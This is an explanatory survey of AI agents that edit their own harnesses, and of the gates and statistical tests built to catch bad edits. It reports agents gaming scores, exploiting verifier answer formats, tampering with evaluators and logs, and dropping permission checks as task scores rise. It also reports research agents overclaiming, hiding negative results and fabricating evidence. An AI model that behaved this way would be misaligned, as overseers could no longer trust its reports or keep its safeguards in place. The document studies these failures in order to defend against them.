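# Predictable failures of self-editing agent loops and the controls built against them

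## What is a self-editing agent loop?

A self-editing agent loop is a cycle in which an AI agent changes its own software, tests the changed version, and keeps or discards it. The agent might rewrite the instructions it starts every task with, write itself a new tool, or alter the code that determines when it stops work on a task. The changes it keeps affect every later task, including later attempts to improve itself. Loops of this kind around full coding agents appeared in 2025, and by late 2026 researchers had published surveys and taxonomies of them.

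The loop repeats the same few steps, so its failures may repeat too. If they do, engineers can build controls before a failure occurs. "Predictable" could mean that someone can name the kinds of failure in advance, estimate how often each occurs, or identify a single bad edit before it runs. These claims differ greatly in strength, and all of them depend on the details of how the loop works.

### Model, agent and harness

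A language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a model plus the software, called the harness, that lets it run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness's work into seven functions: running the main loop and deciding when to stop, offering tools and skills, assembling the text for each model call, keeping memory, shortening that text when it grows too long, sharing out work among subagents, and enforcing permissions while logging what happens.

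A model's harness greatly affects what the model can do. On SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, Wei and colleagues list GPT-5.4-nano at 29.89% with its initial setup and 77.58% after a loop had edited its harness and a skill document. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 76.20% with only an optimised skill. These results help explain why people edit harnesses, but the two setups were not matched for cost, so they don't prove that editing a harness is better than buying a better model.

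A harness loop does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Some self-improving systems do train weights on their own output, but those systems raise separate problems.

Retrying a failed task doesn't count as self-editing either. An agent that fixes the code it wrote and reruns a test is itself unchanged when it starts the next task. The practitioner's essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this iteration rather than self-improvement. Wei and colleagues require that later runs load the accepted change and that the mechanism for making further changes survive. Changing the rules for what to remember meets these conditions, but appending to a log under fixed rules does not.

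### One cycle, step by step

In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simple loop. They gave each of three models a bare harness: a short system prompt, tools for reading, writing and editing files, and a shell for running commands. The loop can change only one file, which sets the instructions, tools, subagents and limits. It cannot change the model or the evaluator (the tests that score each version).

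For example, GLM-5, one of the three models, runs on Terminal-Bench-2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The cycle starts with the incumbent, the version now in use. The agent works through the tasks, and the system stores a trace of each attempt and the evaluator's pass-or-fail verdict.

The system then diagnoses the failures. For each one, it records what the evaluator finally rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what general habit lay behind it. It groups failures that match on all three, because two attempts can both end in a timeout for unrelated reasons and need different repairs. It prioritises large groups that a harness change could plausibly fix.

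The same model then acts as the proposer. It receives these failure patterns, the parts of the harness it may change, a record of behaviour worth preserving, and summaries of earlier attempts. It uses them to write several candidate edits. Each edit has to be small and target one failure pattern, and it comes with a note on the expected effect and what might break.

Testing decides which candidates survive. The system runs every candidate on two groups of tasks: a "seen" group, whose traces the proposer reads, and an "unseen" group, whose traces it never reads. Write $\Delta$ for the change in the number of passes compared with the incumbent. The gate, the rule for accepting an edit, is

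$$\Delta_{\text{seen}} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{unseen}} \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{seen}}, \Delta_{\text{unseen}}) > 0.$$

An edit passes only if the agent solves more tasks in at least one group, seen or unseen, and no fewer in the other. An edit that solves three more seen tasks but one fewer unseen task fails, even though the total went up. Because agents behave differently from run to run, the system attempts each task twice and applies the rule to the combined counts.

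If no candidate passes, the incumbent stays. If several compatible candidates pass, the system merges them into the next version. In the published algorithm, the gate tests each edit separately, and the merged harness becomes the new incumbent without going through the gate itself.

One edit that GLM-5 kept deals with lost shell settings. A path set in one shell session is lost when that session ends, so the agent's next command may not find a program it has just installed. The agent's original opening instruction was only to inspect the workspace and find the smallest relevant place to edit. GLM-5 added that installed tools and environment changes must persist across sessions, named the system folders and startup files to use, and instructed the agent to check that the tool runs. Many accepted edits are ordinary, sensible repairs like this one.

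With all its accepted edits in place, GLM-5's pass rate rose from 46.1% to 57.0% on 64 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The researchers had dropped tasks that needed unstable web resources or image input. With two attempts per task, GLM-5 passed 59 of 128 attempts before the edits and 73 after. The rate rose from 47.7% to 57.0% on the seen group and from 42.9% to 57.1% on the unseen group.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and benchmark, and every final harness scored higher on both groups. Overall gains ranged from 3.5 percentage points, for GLM-5 on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, to 40.6 points for the same model on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. The consistency of the gains is less impressive because the gate rejects any edit that lowers either count. Some gains are also tiny. GLM-5's rise from 48.5% to 50.0% on the unseen SWE-bench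 tasks was one extra pass in 66 attempts.

### What an edit can change, and who writes it

Instructions are the easiest part of an agent to edit, but the survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers methods that edit nearly every part. Some edit memory, such as ReasoningBank, which stores strategies drawn from both successful and failed attempts. Others revise skills, which are packaged procedures for a type of task, sometimes together with the tools those skills call. Control code can be edited too. In Self-Harness, the model MiniMax M2.5 switched on a limit of 50 tool messages, after which the harness sends the agent a message saying that it seems stuck and should take the smallest remaining step.

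The last target is the improver, the part that diagnoses failures and writes edits. Its boundary is unclear. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, treats a skill as a stored update in any form and notes that some skills act on the agent's own configuration. For example, an agent that has learned a procedure for writing new tools has slightly changed its improver.

Self-editing loops differ in who does the editing. In Self-Harness, the same model does the tasks and writes the edits, while in the earlier Meta-Harness, a stronger outside agent revises a weaker agent's harness. Zhou and colleagues add a mixed case, in which the agent proposes a change and a separate role refines or selects it. The proposer may also see more than the latest failures. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), it reads a full record of past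 edits, grouped by the problem each one addressed, which includes both the outcome predicted before testing and the outcome observed.

Gates vary even more. Some memory systems have none and store every new entry. At the other end, *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support system for users of a high-performance computing centre in which human reviewers approve every change that reaches production. There, a change needs to improve its target cases while a set of control cases stays stable.

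### One incumbent or an archive

Self-Harness keeps a single chain of versions, each built on the last. This takes few resources and is easy to audit, but a strict gate on a single chain can discard useful work. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent whose search tool keeps failing. Its first edit only adds logging. The logging doesn't fix the tool, so the score stays the same and a gate that requires a gain rejects the edit, even though the log would have shown that a badly formatted date was causing the failure.

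The alternative is to keep an archive of earlier versions and build on more than one of them. The 2025 systems did this in two ways.

SICA, which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, introduced, stores every version with its results, and the best version so far always writes the next edit to its own code. "Best" combines the benchmark score $p_{\text{score}}$, the cost per problem in dollars and the time in seconds:

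$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{p_{\text{cost}}}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{p_{\text{time}}}{300}\right)\right)$$

Over 15 iterations, SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, but it dropped to 14% after the first edit and to 27% at iteration 13, when a timeout halved the result. The drop at iteration 13 did no lasting damage, because the next edit started from the best version on record and reached the peak. The loop improved scores much less on mathematics and science questions, where the underlying reasoning model already did well alone.

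The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite beneficial. The newer system tests its rewrites instead of proving them, and it keeps an archive of agent versions. It picks a parent from the archive, favoring versions with higher scores and fewer working offspring but leaving every version some chance of selection. The parent studies its own failures, proposes a feature, and writes that feature into a copy of its code. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't score higher than its parent.

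After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks used, up from 20.0%. Its lineage, the chain of versions leading to it, included two agents that scored below their own parents. A loop that accepted only improvements would have rejected both and so would not have produced this lineage. Zhang and colleagues also tried the system without an archive, and it did worse because one poor edit made the following edits harder. That comparison doesn't show whether an archive is better than a gate like the one in Self-Harness, because the version without an archive had no real gate and always built on its latest working copy, even if that copy was worse than the one before.

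The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the hand-written procedure that turned failures into an instruction for the next edit. Its design also assumed that getting better at coding makes an agent better at editing itself, which is reasonable for coding agents but doubtful for, say, an agent that reviews papers. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. In the paper's runs, meta agents wrote themselves a performance tracker and a memory of which versions had done well and why.

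To test whether an editable meta agent helps, the researchers took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot training and gave them an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and gave it 50 iterations to produce a better task agent. Over five runs, the median gain in test accuracy was 0.0 with the original meta agent and 0.630 with the transferred hyperagents. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620 and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Part of the gap arose because the starting task agent scored zero for failing to produce answers in the required format, and the original meta agent mostly failed to fix even that. The advantage shrank when the full system could keep editing for 200 iterations. A fresh start then reached 0.610 and a transferred one 0.640,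 a difference that was not statistically significant.

Even here, part of the loop was fixed. In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change how the system chose parents or scored versions.

### Three sets of tasks

The meaning of a score depends on how the loop has already used the tasks it was measured on. Suppose a team splits 100 tasks into groups of 60, 20 and 20.

The first 60 are development tasks. The loop runs them, reads the failures and writes edits to fix them. The next 20 are validation tasks, which the gate uses to compare each candidate with the incumbent. If the incumbent solves 10 of them and a candidate solves 12, the candidate replaces the incumbent. The last 20 are held-out tasks, used only to measure the final version. Suppose that after thirty rounds the final version solves 15 of the validation tasks and 12 of the held-out ones. The held-out score is the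 fairer measure, because the gate chose this version for doing well on the validation tasks.

Published results don't always keep these apart. Self-Harness uses its "held-out" split in the gate every round, so that split is a validation set in the sense used here, and the 57.1% above is a validation score. Wei and colleagues make the same criticism and add that hiding the traces from the proposer doesn't fix the problem, because the accept-or-reject decisions still depend on those tasks. SICA's 53% was measured on the same 50 tasks it used to help choose its best version.

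The Darwin Gödel Machine provides rare evidence of the gap between scores on the tasks that guide a search and scores on a wider set. Its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks from the coding benchmark Polyglot that guided its search. On the full benchmark, which includes those 50, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about a third smaller. Hyperagents reserved separate test tasks in each domain for the final measurement, and also had separate validation tasks for paper review and mathematics grading.

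### Editing the agent or editing its product

Some loops apply the same propose, test and keep cycle to something other than the agent. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent changes a script that trains a small language model, runs the training for a few minutes, and keeps the change if the model's error on validation text falls. *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that about 700 such experiments produced around 20 changes that transferred, and that these changes cut the time needed to match the older model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. AlphaEvolve, another such system, mutates programs and scores them automatically. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best-known older method.

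In both cases, the agent stays the same from the first edit to the last, and only its product changes.

Evidence from these loops still applies to self-editing agents when the failure comes from a part that both kinds of loop share. A noisy test can let through a useless change to either a training script or a system prompt, and a score that measures the wrong thing misleads both kinds of search. But a bad edit to an agent's own tools or memory affects every task the agent performs afterwards, including writing the next edit, while a bad edit to a training script damages only the script.

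## Which failures recur, and why would they?

A self-editing loop relies on its agent failing in the same ways repeatedly, because repairing a one-off failure wouldn't prevent any later ones. Self-Harness groups failed attempts by cause before it writes an edit. *Regimes* (2026), which describes a similar loop, starts from the premise that long-running agents fail in "repeated, diagnosable ways".

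Besides the agent's failures at its tasks, the loop itself can fail by keeping edits it should have discarded. Those failures are likely to recur because of how the gate selects edits.

### What the gate selects

The gate works from a score alone. One way to think about a version's score is as a sum of five parts:

$$\text{score} = V + g + f + \varepsilon + t$$

Here $V$ is how well the version serves the goal its builders care about. The gap $g$ is the points the test awards for something other than serving that goal. The fit $f$ is an advantage on the test's particular tasks that would vanish on new ones. The term $\varepsilon$ is luck on this run, and $t$ is whatever the version gains by tampering, such as by altering the scoring code. The builders want a higher $V$, but the gate compares totals, so a rise in any of the other four terms counts just as much.

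To get a rough sense of the problem's size, suppose the five parts vary independently from edit to edit, each following a bell curve centred on zero. Then each part's average share of a measured gain equals its share of the total variance. If the true effects of edits have a standard deviation of 1 point, luck has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the other parts are absent, true performance makes up $1/(1+4)$, or a fifth, of the variance. An edit that scores 5 points better then improves true performance by only about 1 point on average, even without any cheating.

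The gate will select for anything that raises the score and differs between candidates, even though real edits won't follow bell curves. Tampering fits a bell curve least, because an edit either rewrites the scoring code or doesn't. Many controls work by reducing these differences between candidates. Repeated runs shrink $\varepsilon$, and putting the scoring code out of the agent's reach should stop rewrites of that code from contributing to $t$.

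The formula describes a single decision, but a loop makes many and keeps the results. Edits accumulate in the same prompt, tools and code, so a new edit may break an earlier one. Each version also inherits any faults the gate missed in earlier versions.

Finally, the score leaves some things out. Suppose an agent asks permission before it deletes files, but the benchmark counts only finished tasks. The agent gets no credit for asking, so an edit can remove this step without lowering the score. If asking uses up turns, the gate may even be more likely to accept that edit.

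This reasoning gives seven classes of failure. No published taxonomy uses exactly this division, which aims to separate failures that need different controls. The table's warning signs for overfitting, tampering and interference follow *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a design framework for self-editing loops.

| Class | Cause | Warning sign | Intended control |
|---|---|---|---|
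| False gain | Chance raises the score of an edit that did not help | The gain disappears when the same version runs again | Repeated runs and a stricter gate |
| Overfitting | Edits fit the tasks the loop has seen | Scores rise on seen tasks but not on new ones | Held-out tasks |
| Proxy gaming | The score measures less than the goal | The score rises while a second measure of the goal does not | Extra measures, and inspection of how the agent passed |
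| Tampering | The loop can change how versions run or how the system scores, selects or records them | Altered test files or missing logs | An evaluator and logs that the agent cannot write to |
| Interference | Edits share the same prompt, tools and code | Edits pass alone but fail together | Tests of the combined version, and ablation (removing one edit at a time to measure its effect) |
| Inherited defect | New versions copy the contents of old ones | One fault appears in several descendants of a version | Provenance (a record of where each edit came from and what builds on it) and rollback |
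| Safety drift | The score leaves out safe behaviour | Permission checks or refusals become rarer as task scores rise | Separate safety tests that can block an edit |

An edit can belong to more than one class of failure. For example, a rule that hard-codes the answer to a task the loop has already seen is overfitting when the loop adds it, and it also becomes an inherited defect if later versions keep it.

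### Goodhart's law

The first four classes are forms of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. False gains belong to this variant. Manheim and Garrabrant write that it "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* describes it as seemingly the easiest variant to beat. These claims are compatible because an imperfect measure will overrate its top scorers, but anyone who knows the size of the noise can estimate by how much, as with the 5 points that shrank to 1.

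Overfitting begins the same way, because the choice of test tasks is partly luck. Stronger selection can turn it into the extremal variant, in which the measure is pushed into a region where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limits. Similarly, passing a set of tests may be good evidence that an ordinary program is correct, but poor evidence when an optimiser has shaped the program around those tests. Much of proxy gaming is of this kind. *Embedded Agency* notes that this variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, so a history of small, harmless gaps between the measure and the goal is little reassurance.

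Tampering with the scoring code matches a causal variant, in which someone changes the measure directly without affecting the goal, as when a teacher changes grades. A footnote adds that if the teacher is an agent whom someone else regulates, the case falls under the adversarial variant instead. A self-editing loop can fit either variant, because the same edit to scoring code is causal if the loop is just its builders' tool and adversarial if the agent has a goal of its own. Putting the scoring code out of the loop's reach addresses both cases.

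The other three classes fit less neatly. Interference and inherited defects arise because each edit builds on earlier ones, which a model of a single selection step doesn't cover. Safety drift is closer to the original idea, since Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the goal depends on several factors and the measure captures only some of them.

### Gaming and conflict in other classifications

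Shah and Kathrotia list five failure modes. The first three degrade the harness from within, and the last two exploit the test environment, the evaluator or the agent's memory. The last column below relates them to the seven classes.

| Failure mode | Cause | Safeguard | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary rules and prompt bloat | The loop mistakes a random slip for a missing rule, adds one and never cleans up | Act only on repeated failures, and prune unhelpful rules | False gain |
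| Tool overload and confusion | Overlapping tool descriptions make the right tool harder to pick | Use few, simple tools, and load descriptions on demand | Interference |
| Conflicting edits | Simultaneous changes to turn limits, output filters and stopping checks break assumptions they share | Edit modules separately, then resolve conflicts in a merge | Interference |
| Benchmark cheating and overfitting | Search rewards edits that find leaked answers or memorise visible tests | Remove version history and network access, and grade on held-out tests | Overfitting, proxy gaming |
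| Tampering with evaluators, logs and memory | These files sit where the agent can write | Make evaluators read-only, and track where memories came from | Tampering, inherited defect |

The fourth mode combines two problems that need different controls. Held-out tasks expose an agent that has memorised the visible tests, but not one that looks up the fix in a repository's version history, because the held-out repositories may have histories too. Shah and Kathrotia drew their list from published work and don't report how often each mode occurs. Their own experiment compares ways of editing a harness.

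*HarnessX* (2026), a harness-editing system, derives an overlapping list of failures from an analogy with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The harness corresponds to the state, an edit to an action and the score to the reward. The system has defences against the counterparts of three known reinforcement learning problems. A model in the role of Critic guards against reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task, by checking whether the traces support an edit's claimed benefit. The gate guards against catastrophic forgetting, where new learning damages old skills, by rejecting any edit that causes a previously solved task to fail. A Planner counters under-exploration by looking for kinds of edit that the loop hasn't tried.

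All three problems still occurred. On GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, an edit in round 10 raised accuracy from 74.8% to 79.6%. The edit improved retrieval, but some of the newly passing tasks passed only because the agent exploited regularities in the answer format that the verifier accepted. This showed up in the traces in the next round, and a later edit restricted the tool to tasks where the agent could check the answer in a second way.

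The forgetting case is more worrying because the gate was meant to prevent it. On a set of telecom customer-service tasks, the loop added a "reminder" rule in each of five consecutive rounds. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as the rules began to conflict. After a sixth reminder, it fell to 80.7%. The gate counted a task as solved if either of two attempts passed, so an agent whose chance of solving a task falls from 90% to 60% still gets credit 84% of the time. Small losses can therefore pass the gate one by one and add up. On GAIA with GPT-5.4 as the agent, a single harness started at 73.8%, never exceeded that score, and finished 15 rounds at 49.5%.

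The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) classifies failures differently. Its broadest category is the self-confirming loop, in which the same model generates and judges the work, so the generator and judge have the same blind spots. It treats reward hacking as a special case and stresses that the general problem "needs no adversary". Among the seven classes, a shared blind spot that raises the score would count as proxy gaming, even though it is unintentional.

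### Failures outside the seven classes

The seven classes cover harm from edits that the loop keeps, so they leave out under-exploration, in which the loop stops producing useful edits. In one HarnessX run on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the edits in rounds 4 to 7 were mostly to prompts, and each round gained less than 1%. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* has two related categories, loss of diversity and "frame lock-in", in which accumulated context keeps an agent using its earlier approach.

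Chen and Feng (2026), in *MedForge-RSI*, study a loop that improves a detector of faked medical scans by adding notes and image-analysis tools while the model's weights stay fixed. They ran 49 configurations for 20 rounds each. Across the 18 learning configurations, the final version scored an average of 3.0 points below the best round. They attribute the decline to a shrinking supply of learnable errors and to repetitive or noisy proposals. Selection probably explains part of the gap too, since the best of 20 noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one, but five configurations lost 4.5 points or more.

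The same study found a failure that no edit caused. A five-character bug in the gate's scoring code made the incumbent and the candidate tie every time, so every proposal passed. The loop had no access to that code, so this wasn't tampering, and isolating the evaluator would not have helped. A broken evaluator lets in edits from all seven classes. Chen and Feng's remedy is a health check that disregards a round's test results if the evaluator can't reproduce at least 70% of the predictions already known to be correct.

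The affected run finished at 69.5%, while the same configuration with a working gate reached 87.0%. Chen and Feng attribute the whole 17.5-point difference to the gate. This probably overstates the gate's effect, because the working configuration reached only 76.5% and 74.5% when they repeated it with different training images.

For Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, the trouble lies in edits that never happen. They built a system that carries out scientific research, and they describe six ways in which it fails to learn from its trials:

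- A finished paper hides weak evidence.
- A small pilot turns into a broad claim.
- The system keeps optimising a measure that a trial has shown to be faulty.
- Lessons sit in notes that never reach the role that needs them.
- Extra trials don't improve the choice of later ones.
- Process faults return because the harness stays the same.

For each of the six failures, they specify a missing "update path" from the lesson to later behaviour. They drew the list from their own system's records and a comparison with earlier designs, and they don't claim it is exhaustive. They counted eight successful repairs in their audit, but that is little evidence of how often the six failures occur.

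This advice is in tension with Shah and Kathrotia's warning about their first failure mode, in which a harness accumulates rules for problems it never had. Both papers, however, favor waiting for a failure to repeat before changing the harness.

### Counts from research agents

The largest count of failures comes from agents that don't edit themselves. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of harness and model on 100 research tasks each. Experts read complete records of the runs and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. An AI judge then checked all 800 runs for these patterns and recorded 12,712 instances, about 16 per run. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

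Four patterns were among the ten most common in every combination: overclaiming while hiding negative results, drawing conclusions the method doesn't support, substituting an easier metric, and validating a result in a way that couldn't fail. The most common pattern overall, in which an agent found a serious flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion anyway, appeared in 82.5% of runs. Fabrication varied much more between combinations. Invented evidence appeared in 13 of 100 runs for one combination and 61 for another, and invented results appeared in between 3 and 36.

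Fei and colleagues conclude that the shared failures come from the models rather than any particular harness. Shah and Kathrotia report nearly the opposite, based on studies that ran the same model in several harnesses and found that the dominant failures varied with the harness's design. The 800 runs can't settle this because no model ran in more than one harness, and six of the eight combinations used Claude Code as the harness. Broad categories such as overclaiming are also more likely to recur everywhere than narrow ones.

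These counts support the idea that agents fail in recognisable ways, but they aren't failure rates for self-editing loops. An agent that overclaims in a research report might also overclaim in the note that accompanies an edit, though Fei and colleagues didn't test that.

### Class, rate and individual edit

Predicting the class of a failure is the easiest of the three kinds of prediction, and it is enough to decide which controls to build. Separate lists of failures have score exploitation and conflicting edits in common. Edits conflicted in one of Chen and Feng's runs, where seven individually safe changes were entered as a batch and the detector swung from calling too many genuine scans fake to missing 28% of the fakes. *HarnessX* named its three problems from theory and then found an example of each, but that isn't a demanding test, because the categories are broad and there were many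 rounds on five benchmarks. It calls the analogy a "design checklist" that does not predict which problem will come first, when, or how severe it will be.

Failure rates matter for deciding how many resources to give each control, but they don't transfer easily. In the simple model above, they depend on how noisy the benchmark is, how far the score departs from the goal and what the agent can write to, all of which differ between systems. Chen and Feng's repeated runs show how much can change when only the training images differ. A team can measure some rates in advance, though. For example, it can compare two identical copies of an agent and count how often the gate would accept the second as an improvement.

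Predicting that a particular edit will do harm is the hardest, but it would also be the most useful, because a loop could reject the edit without testing it. The telecom case is discouraging. Each HarnessX edit comes with a list of the tasks it should affect, and in the five rounds before the collapse, 41 of 45 predicted changes came true. The Critic warned that all five edits were of the same type, but it approved the sixth because the earlier predictions had been so accurate and the record showed no regressions.

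## How often does a loop keep an edit that did not help?

Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks, and a loop tries 20 edits that do nothing. The loop scores each edited version once on 50 tasks. All 20 versions are equally good, but their scores scatter by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 7.1 \text{ percentage points.}$$

On average, the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best version will therefore score about $50 + 1.87 \times 7.1 \approx 63\%$, and a loop that keeps it will record a 13-point gain from an edit that did nothing.

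The expected best score climbs as the loop tries more useless edits:

| Useless edits tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 50% | 54% | 58% | 61% | 63% | 68% |

A larger test reduces the problem slowly. With 200 tasks instead of 50, the best of 20 useless edits still scores about 57%.

Candidates chosen for their high scores tend to score lower when measured again, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. In one run of the loop in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), three accepted harnesses scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when they passed the gate. When the researchers measured them again, they scored 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305, an average drop of 0.03.

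A lucky score also distorts later decisions if the loop keeps it as the incumbent's record. The next candidate has to beat a score that the incumbent couldn't reach again, so a neutral edit looks like a regression. The researchers call this "ratchet slippage" and counter it by scoring each newly accepted harness again before judging the next candidate. They also require evidence that an edit's code ran at least once during the test, because code that never ran can't have caused a gain.

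### The odds for a useless edit

Many gates compare a single candidate with the incumbent and accept it if it scores higher, a rule known as greedy acceptance. If the two versions are identical, they tie with some probability $\pi$, and otherwise each is equally likely to score higher. The gate therefore accepts the useless edit with probability $(1-\pi)/2$, as *Masked Erosion* (2026) points out. On 50 tasks with a 50% success rate, $\pi$ is about 8%, so the gate accepts the edit about 46% of the time.

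The Self-Harness rule is stricter because a candidate must not score lower on either of two groups of tasks. *Masked Erosion* calculates that an identical copy passes at most a third of the time when a gate applies this rule to two halves of a test and scores each version once. In the 50-task example, the figure is about 30%. The calculation doesn't cover Self-Harness itself, which attempts each task twice.

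The share of accepted edits that are useless depends on both these odds and how good the proposals are. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposals truly add 5 points and the other 90 do nothing. The greedy gate will accept about 7 of the good edits and 41 of the useless ones, so 86% of the edits it keeps are useless. If half of the proposals were good, about 41% of the edits the same gate kept on the same tasks would be useless.

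### How many tasks a fair test needs

Telling a real 5-point gain from luck takes far more than 50 tasks. Suppose a team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If the two versions run on separate sets of tasks, each needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570 \text{ tasks.}$$

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance, and 0.25 is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result at a 50% success rate. The Self-Harness experiment on Terminal-Bench-2.0 had 64 tasks.

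Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce this number, because only the tasks where one version passes and the other fails help show which is better. If the versions disagree on a share $d$ of the tasks, the 0.5 in the formula's numerator becomes roughly $d$. Suppose the candidate alone passes 10% of the tasks and the incumbent alone passes 5%. Then $d$ is 0.15, and about 470 tasks are enough. If the agent is so erratic that the two versions' results on a task are unrelated, $d$ would be about 0.5, and pairing would not reduce the number of tasks needed.

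In a simple paired test, each disagreement between the candidate and the incumbent is like a fair coin toss if the candidate is no better. The gate calculates how often a fair coin would produce a result at least this good. If ten disagreements favor the candidate and one goes against it, the edit passes at the 5% level, because a fair coin would do that well only 0.6% of the time. *Masked Erosion* includes a gate of this kind. *SAGE* (2026) adds a cap on regressions and sets a higher bar than a fair coin when breaking a task does more harm than fixing one does good. Its gate keeps the incumbent when the evidence is unclear.

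### Testing by betting

The coin-toss test gives its 5% guarantee only if the team fixes the number of tasks in advance. Someone who checks after every task and stops at the first good result will accept too many useless edits. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposed a gate that can check after every task and stop early without losing its guarantee. It treats each comparison as a betting game with imaginary money:

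1. The gate starts with a wealth of 1.
2. It runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same task, and ignores the task if both pass or both fail.
3. At each disagreement, it bets half of its wealth on the candidate. If the candidate was the one that passed, wealth is multiplied by 1.5. Otherwise it is multiplied by 0.5.
4. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the candidate.

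For example, a candidate might win its first three disagreements, lose the fourth and win the next seven:

| Disagreement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | win | win | win | loss | win | win | win | win | win | win | win |
| Wealth | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.81 | 19.22 | 28.83 |

After the tenth disagreement, wealth is just short of 20, so the gate continues. It accepts the candidate after the eleventh.

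The threshold of 20 corresponds to a 5% error rate. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a win is no more likely than a loss, so each bet multiplies wealth by at most $0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$ on average. Average wealth over many such candidates therefore never rises above 1. If more than one in 20 of them reached a wealth of 20, those candidates alone would push the average above 1. So at most 5% can reach the threshold, however often the gate checks. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

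In exchange for this freedom, the betting gate requires more evidence. A candidate that never loses needs eight wins to pass it, but only five to pass the coin-toss test at the same level. Betting half the current wealth each time suits large improvements, but if a better candidate wins only 60% of disagreements, its wealth will usually shrink.

### PACE with and without a real gain

ZayxShawn tested the gate on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. The loop could change only the system prompt, and a separate language model proposed one edit per round. Both gates used 40 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. ZayxShawn then audited each accepted edit on 120 other problems. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy did not rise, and as harmful if accuracy fell.

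In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a damaging instruction, so deleting it was a large, real improvement. The second experiment had no planted improvement, and the agent's answers varied randomly from run to run.

| Real gain available | Model | Greedy: accepted per run | Greedy: false | Greedy: harmful | PACE: accepted per run | PACE: false | Accuracy change in points, greedy / PACE |
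|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 1.0 | 0% | +57 / +57 |
| Yes | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 1.0 | 0% | +54 / +74 |
| No | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | not reported | 0.3 | 33% | −5 / 0 |
| No | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | not reported | 0.3 | 33% | −3 / −1 |
| No | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | not reported | 0.0 | none accepted | 0 / 0 |

When the real improvement was available, PACE accepted it in every run and accepted nothing else. The greedy gate usually accepted the improvement too, but it also accepted useless edits. The 20-point difference in accuracy for the 3B model isn't reliable, because the greedy results varied widely over only five runs.

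When there was no real gain, greedy acceptance constantly let through edits that did not help, though most did limited damage. The 3B model kept about 13 edits per run, all of them false improvements according to the audit, and its score ended where it began. Only the 0.5B model clearly got worse, losing 4.9 points.

PACE's 33% false rates for the two smaller models are presumably averages over three runs. PACE averaged 0.3 acceptances per run, so it accepted only one edit for each model across all three, and a third of one edit can't be false. If the rates are averages, that one edit was false for each model. This is still far better than the greedy gate, which made about 60 acceptances for the 0.5B model.

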